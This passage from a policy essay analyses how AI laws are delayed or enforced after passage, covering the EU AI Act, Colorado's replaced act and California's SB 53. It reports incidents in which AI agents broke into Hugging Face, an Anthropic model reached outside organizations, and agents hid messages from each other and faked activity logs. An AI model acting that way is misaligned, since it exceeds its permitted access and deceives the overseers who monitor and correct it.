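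If the two are inseparable, the terms will move together, with Republicans accepting stricter duties as Democrats concede more preemption. The states can change those terms while Congress negotiates. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and if those states pass their own frontier laws in 2027, developers will value a single national standard more and may accept stricter duties to get it. The state laws that Congress was trying to displace would then have partly shaped a federal law passed in 2028.

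## Delay and enforcement after a law is passed

Developers will make concessions to escape state laws only if they expect the states to enforce them. Passing a law doesn't guarantee enforcement, because opponents can still postpone it, weaken it or persuade officials not to enforce it. The EU's AI Act, Colorado's 2024 AI Act and California's SB 53 were all passed long enough ago to compare. Colorado's act addressed discrimination rather than frontier models, but it is the best example of how an American AI law can fail after a governor signs it.

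### Why passage changes the contest

Legislators get most of the credit for a law on the day they pass it, and public attention then moves on. The companies it covers must comply with it every year, so their lawyers comment on draft guidance, meet the officials who will enforce it and ask legislators for amendments. If political economy determines whether proposals succeed, costly rules should weaken during this period.

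Drafting also matters more after passage, because officials have to apply the law. They need staff, the power to demand documents, and duties clear enough for a court to recognize a breach. Each requirement adds another point at which implementation can fail, a problem Pressman and Wildavsky described in their study of Oakland.

A distant start date gives opponents more chances to weaken or delay a law. Suppose that in each legislative session they have a 25% chance of postponing or gutting a law that has not yet taken effect. A law that starts before the next session avoids this risk. If one session passes before the start date, the law has a 75% chance of surviving intact, and if three pass, it has a 42% chance. Besides delaying the law, a postponement may give opponents another session in which to try again.

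The smaller a law's maximum fine, the more compliance depends on the enforcer's discretion. Suppose a company would save $300,000 by ignoring a duty. Under California's SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million, the company has a financial reason to comply only if it thinks the chance of paying that fine is at least 30%. Under Europe's law, the maximum is 3% of revenue. If the company's revenue is $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, and a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. Agencies rarely impose the maximum, and companies also worry about their reputations, but California's law still depends far more than Europe's on an official's willingness to sue.

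### Europe's dispute over foundation models

The EU's AI Act almost had no binding rules for general-purpose models. When the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text in autumn 2023, the Parliament wanted duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

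Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, lobbied against the duties. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company and held shares in it. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Callander's account, in which political power depends on jobs, money and popularity, doesn't explain Mistral's influence very well, since the company had few employees and hardly any revenue. Governments listened because they hoped Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

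Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model had some documentation and copyright duties, and those whose models passed the threshold of 10^25 operations had heavier safety duties. None of the models Mistral had released by then came near the threshold, and open-source models below it were exempt from most of the documentation duties. Less than three months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of Parliament complained that the talk of an independent European champion had misled them.

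The political explanation fits the dispute better than the three governments' argument about design, which was that nobody had tested rules for such models and a statute could not keep up with them. Every other EU government faced the same uncertainty, but the strongest opposition came from France and Germany, which had the most prominent developers to protect.

### The Code of Practice

The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the AI Act kept their idea of a code. It states developers' duties broadly and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The argument over how strict the rules should be thus moved from elected legislators to working groups that few voters followed.

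The code was due on May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the riskiest models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must therefore find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

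Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organizations have signed a separate code of practice on labeling AI-generated content.

### Why Europe postponed one set of rules and kept another

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Help Net Security reports that most of these rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change.

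Supporters of the postponement pointed to missing standards. The Act requires, for example, that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy and human oversight, and it relies on technical standards to turn such requirements into tests that engineers can run. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they were far behind, so companies would have had to guess what the law required.

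Industry and governments had also pressed for delay. In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and the Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules in general. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

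The companies had asked the Commission to pause the rules for both models and high-risk systems. They got a delay only for high-risk systems, where the standards were missing, and not for models, where a code was ready. This supports the design explanation. But the two sets of rules also affect different companies. The high-risk rules cover thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whereas the strictest rules for models apply to a few developers, most of them American. A politician who cared only about helping European industry would therefore also have delayed only the high-risk rules.

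The Commission first proposed postponing the high-risk duties until soon after the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards bodies finish early. Missing standards explain why legislators wanted a delay, but not why they stopped tying its length to the standards.

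The standards may have been late partly because of company incentives. Companies supply many of the experts who write them, and a company that dislikes a legal duty has little reason to hurry. This is a suspicion, though, and writing standards for a new technology is slow even when everyone cooperates.

The same package made the Act stricter in one respect. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over manipulated sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Voters could easily understand the scandal, which probably helped legislators add the ban within the year even as they postponed other rules that voters had hardly heard of.

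### The AI Office begins to enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

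The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and the office had about 125 the following year. Many of them fund research or promote the use of AI, so the number who supervise developers is much smaller. The office also has to oversee AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But it can focus on a small number of companies. It is also preparing its own secure environments for testing models, which may make it less dependent on what developers tell it.

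The office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The duty to publish had by then applied for a year, so many companies had evidently ignored it while nobody could fine them.

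It is less clear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding but adds that, for AI systems at least, a "simple" request creates no obligation to respond, and only a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The first requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies. But the AI Act allows fines for developers who fail to comply with requests about models, so ignoring one would be a considerable risk.

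Political conditions had changed by then. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to both companies because it thought the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that enforcement had started.

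Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that people disagree about whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test involving an unreleased model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which asks them to manage risks during development too. If the Act does not cover the incidents, it has a serious design gap, because a developer's most capable model is usually unreleased.

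The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model developer by early December 2026, but this is not yet a sign of weakness. Under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms, it imposed its first fines 13 months after the main duties began to apply. At the same pace, its first fine on a model developer would come in September 2027. The Commission is evidently willing to penalize American companies, since it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. Segerie's warning that the AI Act might produce no meaningful penalties could still prove right, but nobody can judge it for at least another year.

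### Colorado's two years of postponement

Enforcement of Colorado's act never reached a first request for information. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he stated his reservations, including that it regulated the results of AI use whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. He also worried that it would burden an important industry and add to a patchwork of state laws.

| Date | What happened | Who sought it |
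| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Polis signs the act, to start on February 1, 2026 | Its sponsors, led by Robert Rodriguez |
| June 2024 | Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promise to revise it | The governor and technology companies |
| May 2025 | A rewrite fails at the end of the session | Rodriguez proposed it; technology companies thought it did too little |
| August 2025 | A special session moves the start to June 30, 2026 | Polis, Weiser and business groups wanted a longer delay |
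| April 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department sue; Weiser agrees not to enforce the act for now | xAI and the Trump administration |
| May 2026 | A narrower law replaces the act, to start on January 1, 2027 | The governor's working group |

Legislators came to the August 2025 special session hoping to rewrite the act, but settled for postponing it after talks broke down over how to divide liability between the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. Colorado's regular session runs from January to May, so the five-month delay, from February to the end of June, gave opponents a whole extra session before the act was due to take effect, and they used it to replace the act.

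The court order of April 2026 was also only a limited defeat for the act, because no judge decided whether the act was constitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that xAI and Attorney General Weiser had agreed on the order's terms. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until the state had finished writing rules under the act or its replacement, and Weiser would not enforce the act until the court had ruled on that request.

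Weiser may have seen no point in defending an act that legislators were about to replace. But he could suspend it by agreement only because no one else could enforce it. If rejected job applicants had been able to sue under the act, his promise would not have bound them, and companies would have had to prepare for the June start date.

### Which of Colorado's drafting problems were real

Some of the complaints about the act were fair. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision about someone's job, loan or housing, and it defined that term so broadly that it could include software whose output a manager barely considered. Developers had to guard against discrimination they could reasonably foresee, although the developer of a general tool often can't know how its customers will use it. The attorney general could have clarified these duties by writing rules, but the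 act did not require him to, and he had not finished any by April 2026.

The replacement dealt with some of these problems through more careful drafting. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* lists many uses it excludes, such as calculators, spell-checkers and chatbots that only answer questions. The old act had already excluded calculators and spell-checkers in most circumstances, so it was less careless than this list suggests.

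Legislators dropped both the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. The need for better drafting does not explain these changes, which were the largest, because legislators could have defined the duty more clearly or kept the assessments for only the riskiest uses. A company must now tell people when it uses a system the law covers, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days and, in some cases, let a person review it. Rodriguez told CBS News that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, which sounds like a remark about politics as much as drafting.

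Some of the changes are worse for companies. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the new law has no exemption for small businesses and no longer protects companies that follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected person as a separate violation, a company that wrongly handled 1,000 job applications could owe $20 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the attorney general is again the only enforcer, and National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) reports that companies will have a conditional 60-day period to correct violations.

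The vague wording gave opponents a respectable reason to reopen the act, and their political strength determined how much of it they removed. Governor Polis's reservations helped them from the start, because companies knew he would probably sign a weaker law.

### California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026. Newsom had signed it after the legislature finished for the year, so opponents had no session in which to postpone it. The law also didn't need to wait for technical standards, because it prescribes none for what companies disclose, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The lack of standards also leaves officials with less to enforce.

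The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for fines. Large developers that assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally must also send the office summaries of those assessments, but developers that make no such assessments have no summaries to send. The summaries are due every three months or, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

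Attorney General Rob Bonta began preparing before the law took effect. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In early 2026 he told Reuters that his office was building an AI oversight program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. He emphasized harms from chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or give instructions for suicide, and he was already investigating xAI over Grok's sexualized images. Voters understand these harms better than the risk of an AI catastrophe, so an elected attorney general with limited staff has good reason to start with them.

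The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping the safeguards could be illegal.

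OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a weakness in SB 53's design. Because a company writes its own framework, it can benefit from making it vague. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The attorney general would have to spend money on experts and lawyers for a case he might lose, and each violation would bring at most $1 million. He might reasonably choose a different case even if he disliked OpenAI's explanation.

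### The attack that nobody had to report

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why he may have been right. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

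- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior.
- The episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They also pointed out that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether its model was deceptive, although a report is meant to start that investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

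The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing, when outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the first condition easier to satisfy, but not the last.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested autonomous behavior and a serious failure of a developer's controls as incidents, though only if they increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53's definition is narrower partly for political reasons. Only weeks before the law passed, negotiators limited the reporting of stolen models to cases of death or injury.

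OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and invited the investigators in, but it limited their review to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards or how well it had responded. A law that required a report and let officials ask further questions could have covered the safeguards and the response.

### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack, but a news search and a general web search found no lawsuit, settlement or fine under SB 53. He probably has not sued a major developer, because he would have to file the case in court and reporters would almost certainly notice. The searches could have missed a confidential inquiry, a warning letter or a change that a company made to avoid a lawsuit. When the Midas Project made its accusation, Bonta's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

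Outsiders can't count incident reports either, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and governor every year, but it must leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. A low incident count in the first report could mean that companies had few incidents, that they failed to report them or that the legal definition excluded most of them.

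Public attention to AI rose after SB 53 passed, contrary to the usual pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This would address the kind of attack that OpenAI's own agents had just carried out.

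According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom went further on September 18 by asking state agencies how to require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and a way to shut models down. He also asked how to make companies report more cases in which they lose control of a model. Some of these measures had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024. The state published its recommendations on November 18, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Legislators could have widened the definition of an incident at any time, so the political change explains the new proposals better than any improvement in drafting.

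California still has many decisions to make under the existing law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Few people know enough to advise the state on these questions, and developers can hire them too. One of the report's co-authors now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind SB 53, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

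### What makes a law easy to stall

The AI Act's two sets of rules had such different fates that they are best treated as separate cases.

| | EU rules for models | EU high-risk rules | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned wait before duties applied | 12 months, with fines after 24 | 24 to 36 months | 20 months | 3 months |
| Depended on later standards or rules | Yes, on a code that was ready just in time | Yes, on standards that were late | Partly, on state rules that were never finished | No |
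| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |
| Main pressure for delay | European companies | European companies and some governments | Governor, technology companies, then the Trump administration | Little after passage |
| Result | Started on time | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Postponed, then replaced | Started on time |

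Only the rules with the shortest waits before taking effect started on time. Late standards gave the EU's legislators a good reason for delay, and opponents of Colorado's law could point to duties that nobody had clarified. Drafters could avoid some of this delay by making the simplest duties take effect at once and specifying what companies must do if a standard is late.

But the rules that started on time also had fewer powerful opponents. SB 53 required little, and Newsom had called it a model for other states. Polis had doubted Colorado's act from the day he signed it. With only four cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the start dates rather than the opposition. Stricter laws may also need later start dates because companies have more to prepare, so a late start date may partly be a sign that a law was strict enough to attract opponents.

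Colorado and California both made the attorney general the sole enforcer, so having a single enforcer does not by itself explain why a law stalls. It made a difference in Colorado because the attorney general had wanted a delay. The effect is harder to see in California because an official who decides not to sue doesn't have to announce it. Allowing private lawsuits would reduce the attorney general's discretion but create much more opposition before passage.

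These comparisons are provisional, and the evidence is much better on delay than on enforcement. No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the AI Act or SB 53, and Colorado never applied its 2024 act to anyone.

Illinois will offer a cleaner comparison in 2027 because its frontier law's duties on audits and safety frameworks start a year after the rest of the law. Opponents will have a full legislative session to postpone those duties. If they try and fail, a long wait is less risky for a law than Colorado's experience suggests. If they delay the audits but not incident reporting, the later start date may be one reason, although audits also cost companies more.
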